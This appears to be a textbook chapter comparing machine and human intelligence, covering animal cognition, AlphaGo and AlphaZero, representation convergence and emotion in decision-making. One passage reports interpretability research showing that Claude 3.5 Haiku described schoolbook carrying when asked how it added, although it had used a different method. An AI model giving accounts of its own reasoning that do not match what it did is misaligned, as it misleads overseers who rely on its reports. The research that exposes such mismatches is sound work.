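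John Haugeland, a philosopher who wrote about artificial intelligence in the 1980s, thought that "artificial" could mean either imitation or synthetic. A jeweller can make an imitation diamond from cubic zirconia, a different substance that sparkles in much the same way. A laboratory can also make a synthetic diamond by subjecting carbon to great heat and pressure, and this is a real diamond even though it didn't come out of the ground. Haugeland thought the founders of artificial intelligence were aiming for the synthetic kind, a machine that was really intelligent and didn't merely look it.

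His diamond example works differently from the aeroplane. Anything that moves through the air under its own control is flying, whatever it is made of, but a stone that looked perfect to every customer would still be a fake diamond if its atoms were wrong. Searle's view makes understanding more like diamond than flight, because he thinks it depends on the powers of the material. Block's view lies between the two. He thinks it matters how a system processes information internally, but many materials might do that equally well.

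A jeweller can tell diamond from cubic zirconia by testing how well the stone conducts heat, since diamond conducts it far better. Nobody has a comparable test for understanding. Searle hasn't said which of the brain's powers a machine would need in order to understand, so we can't check whether a machine has them.

People who buy diamonds for drills and saws, unlike those who buy them for rings, want something that cuts. Cubic zirconia is a poor substitute here because it is too soft for most of this work. But cubic boron nitride, a synthetic material that contains no carbon, cuts hardened steel better than diamond does, because hot iron reacts with diamond and wears it away. Nobody pretends that it is diamond. A machine might compare to a human thinker in the same way, choosing well and believing what the evidence supports without having whatever Searle means by understanding.

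## Forms of intelligence unlike the human

Hayes and Ford welcomed the prospect of inhuman intelligence, which can differ from ours in at least five ways. Its material may be silicon instead of living cells. Its mechanism, the steps that take it from a problem to an answer, may be unfamiliar. It may have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses, like a program that can prove theorems but miscounts the letters in a word. It may sort the world using concepts that people don't have, or it may pursue goals that no person would.

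These differences can occur separately. An emulation of an accountant's brain would be made of different material but could otherwise be much like her. If she learned to add by picturing abacus beads, she would have a new mechanism for arithmetic but the same brain, and she would get the same answers. A stroke might leave her unable to recognise faces, which would change her profile of abilities without affecting her concepts of income and tax. A course in statistics would give her the concept of variance without changing what she wanted. If she then began stealing from her clients instead of saving them money, she would have new goals but could pursue them with the same skills.

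She would still think like a human being after these changes, because other people also picture beads, fail to recognise faces and steal. A mechanism, profile, concept or goal is non-human only when it falls outside the range that people show, and this is a matter of degree. The five also depend on one another to some extent. Nobody can want to avoid tax without some concept of tax, and a mechanism that needed an hour for each step could not catch a ball. Emotion may be a further difference or part of the human mechanism.

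### A space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying this variety as a whole. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and then explain their abilities by the "virtual machines" inside them, rather than divide the universe into things with minds and things without. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as a program running on another machine, like the simulated calculator on a laptop.

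Sloman also expected the space of possible minds to contain many gaps rather than form a smooth series. A calculator, for example, either has a memory for storing an intermediate result or doesn't, and adding one suddenly changes which sums it can do. In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He argued that comparing designs usually reveals trade-offs instead of a single winner. This agrees with Russell's bounded optimality, in which the best program depends on the machine and its environment.

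The computer scientist Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, extends the space to include extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial intelligence that people might build. Calling it a space suggests that minds have positions in it, that there are distances between them, and that the human part has some definite size, and each of these ideas needs a defence.

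Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, so each mind corresponds to a whole number, which gives it a position among possible minds. Someone who agreed with Penrose would object that this leaves out human minds. Even if every mind is a program, the gap between two numbers doesn't measure how different the minds are. Changing one digit of a program may stop it from working, and two programs with very different numbers may behave identically.

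Yampolskiy also proves that there are infinitely many minds. If we copy a mind whose favourite number is 7 and change the favourite number to 8, we have a new mind by his standard, and we can repeat the step forever. This proof doesn't support his conclusion that human minds occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, because we could start with a human mind and produce infinitely many human-like minds in the same way.

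The Czech scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested giving each ability its own axis. We can then measure the distance between minds, once we have chosen the abilities and a scale for each. But a list of mostly social skills would put a crow nearer to us than a chess program, and a list of mostly calculation skills might do the opposite. The idea of a space is a useful reminder that minds could vary in many ways, but we need evidence from actual animals and machines to learn how far they do vary.

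### Crows and octopuses

In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and her colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows with tubes in which food floated too far down for the birds to reach. The researchers had already trained them to drop stones into a tube. The crows mostly chose a tube of water over a tube of sand, sinking objects over floating ones, and solid objects over hollow ones. These choices raise the water faster and bring the food within reach.

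The crows failed two harder tests. They didn't prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, although each stone raises the water further in a narrow tube. In the other test, a hidden pipe connected the tube of food to one of two tubes beside it, so stones dropped into the connected tube raised the food. The crows didn't learn which tube to use. This suggests that they knew something about how water and stones behave, and were confused when they couldn't see the cause. If they had simply been repeating whatever brought the food closer, that method would have worked here too.

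A crow's brain is very different from ours. According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, the forebrains of birds and mammals have evolved separately since their last common ancestor, around 324 million years ago. It also reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, have abilities on a par with those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. In mammals, complex thought depends on the cortex, a sheet of tissue with layers and columns. In birds, most of the corresponding tissue forms clusters. Researchers have found layers and columns there too, but according to *Conscious birds*, only in the areas that process sensory information.

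In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and their colleagues compared how such sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. The circuits do similar work in birds and mammals, but their neurons form in different parts of the embryo's brain and at different times. The researchers concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately. According to *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, recent comparisons show that most kinds of neuron that inhibit other neurons have stayed much the same in both groups, while the kinds that excite them have diverged.

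An animal can solve problems as well as an ape without an ape's cortex, which supports multiple realisability for mechanisms. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* also lists four features that evolved independently in birds and mammals: many neurons in the areas that combine information, a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of dopamine to these areas, and similar activity behind short-term memory. Features that evolved twice may be hard to do without. Whether a crow and an ape reason by different mechanisms therefore depends on the level of description, because their brains differ in layout but share some principles of operation.

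The octopus is a more extreme case, with about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used octopuses to argue that a mental state such as hunger can't be one particular state of the brain. Both people and octopuses get hungry, and he thought it very unlikely that their brains are in the same physical state whenever they do.

In 2001 Germán Sumbre and his colleagues cut the nerves that connected an octopus's arm to its brain, then stimulated the arm. It reached out almost exactly as an intact arm does, with a bend travelling from the base towards the tip. The arm itself must therefore contain the instructions for the movement. But the brain can also direct the arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze that admitted only one arm, and most of them learned to guide the arm by sight towards food it couldn't taste.

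An octopus divides control of its body between its brain and its eight arms in a way that no person does. This is good evidence that movement is multiply realisable, meaning that differently organised systems can produce it. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because nobody has shown that the arms helped choose a route. A chicken's spinal cord can produce running movements without the brain, and we don't conclude that the spinal cord plans. Octopuses and crows also both think with nerve cells, so neither can show that thinking is possible in a different material.

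### Moves that people had rejected

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone where no strong player would normally put one at that stage, and some commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games to estimate which moves people make, and it gave this one a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But it had also improved by playing against itself, and its search of possible continuations favoured the move. AlphaGo went on to win the game.

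A surprising move can come from a mind that people can understand. AlphaGo differed from a human player in its material and, in this case, its strategy, but it had the same goal as Lee. Once professionals had studied its move, they could appreciate it and explain some of its advantages. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as its own, and he won.

Go programs also fail in non-human ways. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any person. Their program let KataGo surround a small group of the program's stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late, and lost more than 97 per cent of the games. A strong amateur who studied the trick also beat KataGo. A competent human player would notice such a threat,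 so KataGo's mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike any person's.

A machine might also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network and a search of possible continuations. The researchers compared lines of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity after each move as a list of numbers. For one of the layers they studied, the list contained more than 16,000 numbers.

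They then looked for a simple weighting of the numbers that gave a higher total throughout the preferred line than in the rejected one. Suppose the preferred line had only three numbers, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and the rejected line had 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives totals of 0.9 and 0.3. The first number may then reflect something that AlphaZero's play was aiming for. Schut and her colleagues call such a weighting a concept.

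A weighting might be useless, or might describe something every grandmaster knows, so they applied two filters. First, they used example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves, then tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently accounted for it better than the grandmasters' games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

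Finally, they tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
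|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Four players is a very small sample, and no comparison group studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues admit that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general.

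One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Grandmasters know about exposed kings and sacrifices, but this combination was new to this grandmaster, who called a similar idea from another puzzle "not natural".

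AlphaZero's chess concepts differ only partly from human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activity, though it was trained without any human games.

### How a language model adds

Machines can also reach a familiar answer by an unfamiliar method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) partly traces the steps between a prompt and the response of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers used each trace to form a hypothesis about how the model might work, then tested it by altering parts of the model and seeing what changed.

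One prompt was 36 + 59. Schoolchildren add the units to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model instead followed two routes at once. One used only the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a total of around 92. The other used only the last digits to find, as if from a memorised table, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Later parts of the network combined these results to give 95.

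Neither the estimate of 92 nor the final digit of 5 is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by 10.

A child who forgot to carry the 1 would also answer 85. To find out which method produced the mistake, we could try 32 + 44, which needs no carrying. The forgetful child would correctly answer 76, but a system with a poor estimate could still answer 66 or 86. Differences in mechanism can therefore show up in behaviour if we choose the right questions.

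When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the 1. That is a correct way to do the sum, but the model had used a different method. It had learned to add by predicting the answers to sums and to explain addition by predicting how people explain it, and nothing in this training required its explanation to match its method.

People also misreport how they reach decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. The model's misreporting is therefore more like human behavior than its arithmetic is. Still, we can't rely on a machine's own account to tell whether it reasons as we do.

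### Do learning systems converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained in different ways are representing the world in increasingly similar ways. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes from a picture or a piece of text. The researchers suggest that these representations are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to the ideal reality that Plato thought lay behind appearances.

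Huh and his colleagues compared networks that process pictures with networks that process language. Suppose we have a thousand photographs with captions. For each photograph, we find the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, then find the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If four of the ten match, the photograph scores 0.4. Two unrelated networks would average about 0.01 by chance. Larger and more capable language models agreed better with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16. That is far above chance, but the networks still disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten. The researchers left open how much of that disagreement was noise.

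They explain the agreement by what there is to learn. Many networks learn how much more often two things, a and b, occur together than they would by chance. The usual measure is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a) is the probability of a, and P(a, b) is the probability of both a and b. Suppose it is raining in 20 per cent of street scenes, umbrellas appear in 10 per cent, and 8 per cent have both. If rain and umbrellas were unrelated, only 2 per cent would have both. The actual share is four times that, so the PMI is log 4. A network that learned from pictures of these streets and one that learned from descriptions of them should find the same PMI, but only if both records are complete. If photographers put their cameras away when it rains, the pictures will give a different PMI from the descriptions.

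Huh and his colleagues also propose three reasons why networks might come to represent the world in similar ways. Each new task a network must perform rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to find one of those that remain, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Later work has weakened the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a network's performance is linked to its similarity to other networks only when researchers measure similarity by nearest neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the items no longer matched, and checked how far the score for the matched data exceeded the scores for the shuffled data. After the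 correction, most of the similarity in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the networks still had some similarity in which items were neighbours.

Other critics accept that representations align but reject the conclusion that they converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that reality isn't itself a representation, so it's unclear how representations could converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an old problem about what a representation represents. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets that an experimenter throws past it. The signal in its brain may mean "fly" or "fly or pellet", and we can't tell which just by recording when it occurs. Two networks might likewise respond to the same pictures without representing the same thing.

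*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and neural networks both approach the same picture of the world as the networks improve, better networks should also resemble brains more closely. It reviews studies that compared language models with brain scans and finds some support for this prediction.

Language models learn from what people have written, so a resemblance to human brains may show only that they have learned from us. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which Willison (2025) calls a hint of an intriguing level of generalisation. But the writers of all three languages have human bodies and concerns. Photographs have a similar bias, because people usually point the camera at things that matter to them. Agreement among a thousand students who had read the same textbook wouldn't show that any intelligent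 being would agree with them.

AlphaZero is a cleaner test of whether different learners form similar concepts. People invented chess, but AlphaZero learned to play it well without human examples. It developed many of our chess concepts and some that were new to grandmasters. This suggests that different learners facing the same problem tend to develop similar, but not identical, concepts. We should expect less overlap between our concepts and those of a learner that faces different problems.

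### An entirely alien way of thinking

AlphaZero's concepts were strange, but grandmasters could learn some of them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes no sense to suppose a mind so different that people could never translate any of its thoughts.

1. To have a way of thinking, a creature must have beliefs that it could express in a language.
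2. We can find out what its words mean only by working out its beliefs at the same time, from what it says and does in circumstances that we can observe.
3. To do that, we have to assume that most of its beliefs are true by our own standards.
4. If we could translate nothing it said, we would have no reason to think that it was speaking, or that it had beliefs.
5. Therefore nothing could count as evidence of a completely untranslatable way of thinking.

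Disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement. Davidson gives the example of a friend who watches a sailing boat go by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The boat is actually a ketch, which has its rear mast in a slightly different place. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can consider these explanations only because we assume that he sees a boat, that it has masts and that he is talking about it.

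The argument allows for a partly alien mind. Commentators already knew that AlphaGo was playing Go and that its play aimed at winning, so they could ask whether its 37th move was a blunder. If they had not known this, the move would have been just the placing of a stone, neither brilliant nor mistaken.

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that thoughts can exist even if we can't understand them. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so could not understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, even if someone explained them. One of these people might use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that no thoughts are beyond their reach. Nagel saw no reason to think that our own position is different, since there could be beings who understand things that we never could.

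Davidson can answer that the nine-year-olds could translate much of what we say about food, weather and boats, and so would recognise us as thinkers. Nagel's example is therefore a partial failure of translation, which Davidson allows. But it shows that Davidson's argument needs a further assumption to get from "nobody could recognise such a mind" to "there is no such mind". Bacteria existed for billions of years before anyone could detect them. Davidson would say that thought is different, because having beliefs consists partly in being open to interpretation. Someone who thinks a belief is a state inside a system, whether or not anyone can identify it, has no reason to agree.

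The narrower conclusion about recognition is harder to avoid. We can judge whether an action is rational only if we have some idea of the agent's goals and beliefs, and this limits which machines we could ever call rational. If a machine spent years moving stones about a desert and nobody could work out what it was trying to achieve, it might be reasoning superbly, but we couldn't tell it from a broken one.

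## What emotion does in human reasoning

The American psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had worked on pattern-recognition programs, argued in *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963) that human thinking had three features that the programs of his day lacked. It develops over a whole life. It begins in "intimate association with emotions and feelings" and is never entirely separate from them. It nearly always serves many motives at once. A woman playing chess with her brother, for example, may want to win, to cheer him up and to put off the washing-up, whereas a chess program's only goal was to win.

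The point about emotion suggests an argument:

1. Human rationality depends on emotion.
2. Machines lack emotion.
3. Therefore machine intelligence will be different from ours, or deficient.

Step 3 concludes that machine intelligence will be both different from human intelligence and deficient, and the second conclusion needs much more support than the first. Steps 1 and 2 are a reason to expect a difference. To show a deficiency, we would also need to know that nothing except emotion can do what emotion does for people. Fish, for example, depend on gills for oxygen. Whales have no gills, so they must get oxygen differently, but they don't go short of it, because they have lungs. Neisser himself thought the differences between human and machine intelligence mattered little in technical work, but a great deal if people let computers make social decisions.

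### Damasio's patients

Many philosophers have treated emotion as a threat to reason, so step 1 needs evidence. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a tumour from behind Elliot's forehead, along with some damaged brain tissue. His intelligence, memory and language were still good, but he could no longer manage his life. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or subject. He lost his job, went into business with a man his friends distrusted, and lost his savings. He described all this calmly, as if it had happened to someone else. When Damasio gave him imaginary social problems, he thought of many sensible responses but said he still wouldn't know what to do.

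Elliot's damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reports the same combination in other patients with damage there. They did well on tests of intelligence and logic, but they made bad personal decisions and showed little emotion when other people would. He inferred that the lack of emotion helped to cause the bad decisions. His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily), which works roughly like this:

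1. A person learns that a certain kind of situation tends to end badly. The emotion she feels at the time changes her body, for example by quickening her heart or tightening her stomach.
2. Her ventromedial cortex records the link between that kind of situation and that state of her body.
3. When she later considers a similar situation, the link reactivates the state. Her body may really change, or her brain may only produce the activity that such a change would cause.
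4. This state marks the option as bad. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing. Other states mark options as good.
5. She quickly drops the options with bad marks and reasons carefully about the rest.

Suppose a man is choosing among ten possible business partners, and each partnership could turn out in ten ways, so he has a hundred outcomes to consider. If a bad feeling immediately rules out eight of the partners, only twenty outcomes remain. Without such feelings he would have to work through all hundred, which is slow, and he might ignore what past experience should have taught him.

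Damasio and his colleagues tested part of this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to sudden loud noises. But they didn't respond to pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies, though healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did. Their bodies could still produce the response, but not when it depended on what a picture meant.

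This is evidence that the patients' emotions were abnormal, but not yet that the abnormality impaired their decisions. A blow to the head can make someone both deaf and dizzy without either problem causing the other. Damage to the ventromedial cortex might likewise impair emotion and decision-making separately.

### The Iowa gambling task

Standard tests couldn't detect what was wrong with these patients, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game, which researchers now call the Iowa gambling task, in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player has to make as much money as possible, without knowing how the decks differ or that the game will end after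 100 cards.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

Deck A loses an average of $25 per card (100 − 1,250/10). A player who drew only from A and B throughout the game would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500. But the bad decks look better at first. After eight cards from deck B, a player is $800 ahead.

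Bechara and his colleagues compared E.V.R. (probably Elliot under another name) and six patients with similar brain damage with 44 healthy people and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The patients with damage elsewhere did just as well. E.V.R. and the patients like him kept returning to the bad decks until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. E.V.R. played again a month later, the next day, and six months after that, and never improved.

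To test whether the patients loved winning or didn't mind losing, the researchers reversed the game, so that each card brought an immediate loss and the rewards came unpredictably. The patients now avoided the decks that would have paid best in the long run, which neither explanation predicts. In the original game, they had avoided a deck after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, but returned to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had "myopia" for the future, meaning that only immediate prospects guided them.

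Bechara, Damasio and colleagues next wanted to know whether healthy players chose well because they had worked out the game. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), they measured the skin conductance of ten healthy people and six patients during play. After the first twenty cards, and then after every ten, they asked each player to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

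Before they reported any hunch, the healthy players had started to favour the good decks and to sweat more before taking cards from the bad ones. The patients never showed this warning response. By about card 50, all the healthy players had a hunch that A and B were riskier, and by about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never worked out the game but chose well anyway, whereas three patients worked it out and still chose badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that without them, knowledge may not be enough.

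### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said, because people who are asked an open question often leave out what they aren't sure of. They gave twenty students the original questions and another twenty a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and said which deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on.

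Suppose a student said that each card in deck B paid $100 and that one card in ten also carried a penalty of about $1,250. Her figures imply an average loss of $25 a card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25), so she knew enough to avoid the deck, even if she had never done the calculation.

The researchers also changed the definition of a good choice to one from either of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. They did this because a player has only her own experience to go by, and early in the game A and B really have paid better. Most of the students knew of a good deck every time the researchers asked, starting after twenty cards. Slightly more students knew of a good deck than chose from one. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. One of the few exceptions had apparently given up after a second loss of $1,250 and was choosing at random.

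These results undermine the claim that players make good choices before they know why. Maia and McClelland add that the early preference for good decks in the 1997 study was not statistically significant. But they don't claim to have shown that conscious knowledge caused the good choices. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, the students may have given reasons they hadn't used.

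The warning sweat may instead have been a response to the size of the stakes, since decks A and B have larger wins and penalties than C and D. In 2002 Ian Tomb and his colleagues tested this with a version of the game in which the good decks had the larger stakes. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio and his colleagues answered that a bodily state can mark an option as either good or bad. That is possible, but then players can't tell from sweat alone which decks to avoid.

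Maia and McClelland also doubt that the patients were blind to the future. The player pays each penalty immediately, so someone who cared only about the next card would still do best with C and D. A better explanation may be that the patients couldn't abandon a good first impression. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that A and B no longer looked good at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In a simpler task where the rewarded choice changed halfway through, such patients learned the original rule normally but had trouble switching. In an earlier study, some patients with similar damage could say that the rule had changed but carried on as before.

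Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They end by placing somatic markers between what a person knows and what the person does. This is a more modest claim than saying that the body responds to the better choice before the person knows which it is. It could explain why the patients who worked out the game kept losing, but so could damage to any other connection between knowledge and action.

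Later work has left Damasio's account in dispute. Stocco and Fum (2007) note that critics have questioned both what the skin responses mean and what exactly the patients' problem is. A 2013 review by Helen Steingroever and her colleagues found that healthy players often prefer decks with rare penalties, including deck B. If many healthy players don't choose the good decks, a patient's failure to choose them is weaker evidence of anything abnormal.

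The gambling task doesn't show that people need bodily signals to choose well, though the somatic marker hypothesis may still be true. The best evidence for step 1 remains the lives of patients like Elliot, but it is hard to separate their loss of emotion from the other effects of their brain damage.

### Patients who invested better

Emotion can also make choices worse. Most people refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although accepting many such bets would almost certainly make them richer. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues suggested that fear of losing might be the reason, and that people with damage to brain areas involved in emotion would therefore do better.

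Each participant started with $20 and had twenty rounds in which to invest $1 or keep it. If the participant invested, the experimenter took the dollar and tossed a coin. The participant got nothing back on heads and received $2.50 on tails. Investing was therefore worth $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the dollar. Someone who invested every time would finish with less than $20 only if tails came up fewer than eight times, which has a probability of about 13 per cent.

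The participants were 15 patients with damage to emotional circuits, 19 healthy people, and seven patients with damage elsewhere.

| | Damage to emotional circuits | Healthy | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| After investing and losing | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| After investing and winning | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

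The final amounts make the difference look larger than it was, because some groups had luckier coin tosses. On average, someone who invests in 83.7 per cent of rounds should finish with about $24.19, and someone who invests in 57.6 per cent with about $22.88. So the patients' choices were worth about $1.30 more than the healthy group's, and the rest of their lead was luck.

Caution can be rational, as the farmer's early harvest showed, but the healthy participants' reaction to losses is harder to defend. They invested in about 62 per cent of rounds after a win but only about 41 per cent after a loss, although the coin's odds were the same in both cases. The patients with damage to emotional circuits hardly changed how often they invested.

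Their steadiness was profitable only because the bet was good. If tails had paid $1.50, each dollar invested would have returned 75 cents on average, and someone who still invested in 83.7 per cent of rounds would have finished with about $15.80. The study didn't include bad bets, so it can't show whether the patients recognised a good bet or were just willing to gamble. All 15 had also done badly on the Iowa gambling task. Shiv and colleagues point out that players of that game have to discover the odds, whereas investors knew them from the start. They suggest that emotion may help when the odds have to be discovered and hinder when they are known. Shiv warned against concluding that people are better off without emotion. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he stressed that patients with this kind of damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

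Damasio tells two stories about one such patient that show both effects. One winter day the man drove to the laboratory on icy roads and saw other drivers panic, brake and skid. He remembered that he shouldn't brake, felt no fear, and drove gently across the ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the possible weather. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

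### Interrupting and ignoring

The man with the appointment book made no obvious mistake in logic, but he failed to notice that the question wasn't worth half an hour. If emotion normally prevents this kind of failure, it may serve more to manage the reasoner's time than to supply conclusions.

Simon proposed something similar in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), his reply to Neisser. He agreed that emotion played almost no role in existing programs and that most of them seemed to have a single overriding goal, but he didn't think this had to continue. He regarded the brain as a serial processor, which works on one thing at a time. But a person has many needs and faces unpredictable dangers and opportunities, and therefore needs two mechanisms.

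The first mechanism ends goals. A person stops working on something when she achieves it, does well enough, runs out of time or gives up, so she doesn't pursue any single goal forever. The second mechanism interrupts goals. While she works, some part of her keeps monitoring her surroundings and her body, and if something urgent happens, the mechanism suspends the current goal and starts another. Simon thought this interruption mechanism had the properties people usually attribute to emotion. A loud noise, a pain or a sudden memory can set it off, and people learn from experience which things deserve a response.

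In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa was more interested in what a reasoner leaves out. Anyone making a decision knows thousands of facts, nearly all of them irrelevant. She can't check each fact for relevance, because that would mean considering all of them. Logic doesn't help, since it determines which conclusions follow from the facts but not which are worth drawing. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with an imaginary robot that had to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. Its designers had taught it to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb went off while it was still identifying thousands of them and ignoring each one.

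De Sousa argues that emotions make some things stand out and keep others from coming to mind. An angry man notices insults and thinks about revenge, while a frightened one notices exits. They can reason well or badly about these things, but the emotion has already limited what they reason about.

Suppose a woman is filling in her tax return when she hears her young son scream in the garden. If her mind dealt with goals strictly in order, she would finish the return first. On Simon's account, fear suspends that goal and gives her the new goal of reaching her son. On de Sousa's account, fear also directs her attention as she runs. She thinks about where he was playing, whether he could have reached the pond and where she left her phone. She doesn't consider whether the lawn needs cutting, and she doesn't have to decide that this is irrelevant. When she finds that he was screaming with delight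 at a frog, the fear fades, and she can go back to her taxes.

The same example shows how each mechanism can go wrong. Fear interrupted her over what was only a frog, and if she had been cooking, it might also have made her forget the hot oil on the stove. These errors are hard to avoid, because an interruption system that never produced false alarms would probably miss some real emergencies, and a reasoner who never overlooked anything important would have to consider many things that didn't matter. Emotion can therefore be useful overall and still cause errors.

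### Other ways to do the same work

Computers already interrupt themselves. When someone presses a key, the keyboard sends a signal to the processor, which records its place in the current program, handles the key press and then resumes. Designers give some signals priority over others. This meets Simon's basic requirement, but hardly anyone would say that the processor has emotions.

The ability to ignore what is irrelevant is harder to build, as Dennett's robot and Dreyfus's learner driver both suggest, but machines have it in some settings. In Go, AlphaGo's network had been trained to pick out a few promising moves for its search to examine, so the program never had to consider most of the legal ones.

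A machine could also do well at the Iowa gambling task without anything like a body. A simple program could take ten cards from each deck, calculate each deck's average, and then draw only from one of the best decks. Its first forty cards would gain $500 from C and D and lose $500 on A and B. The remaining sixty would gain $25 each on average, so it would finish about $1,500 ahead.

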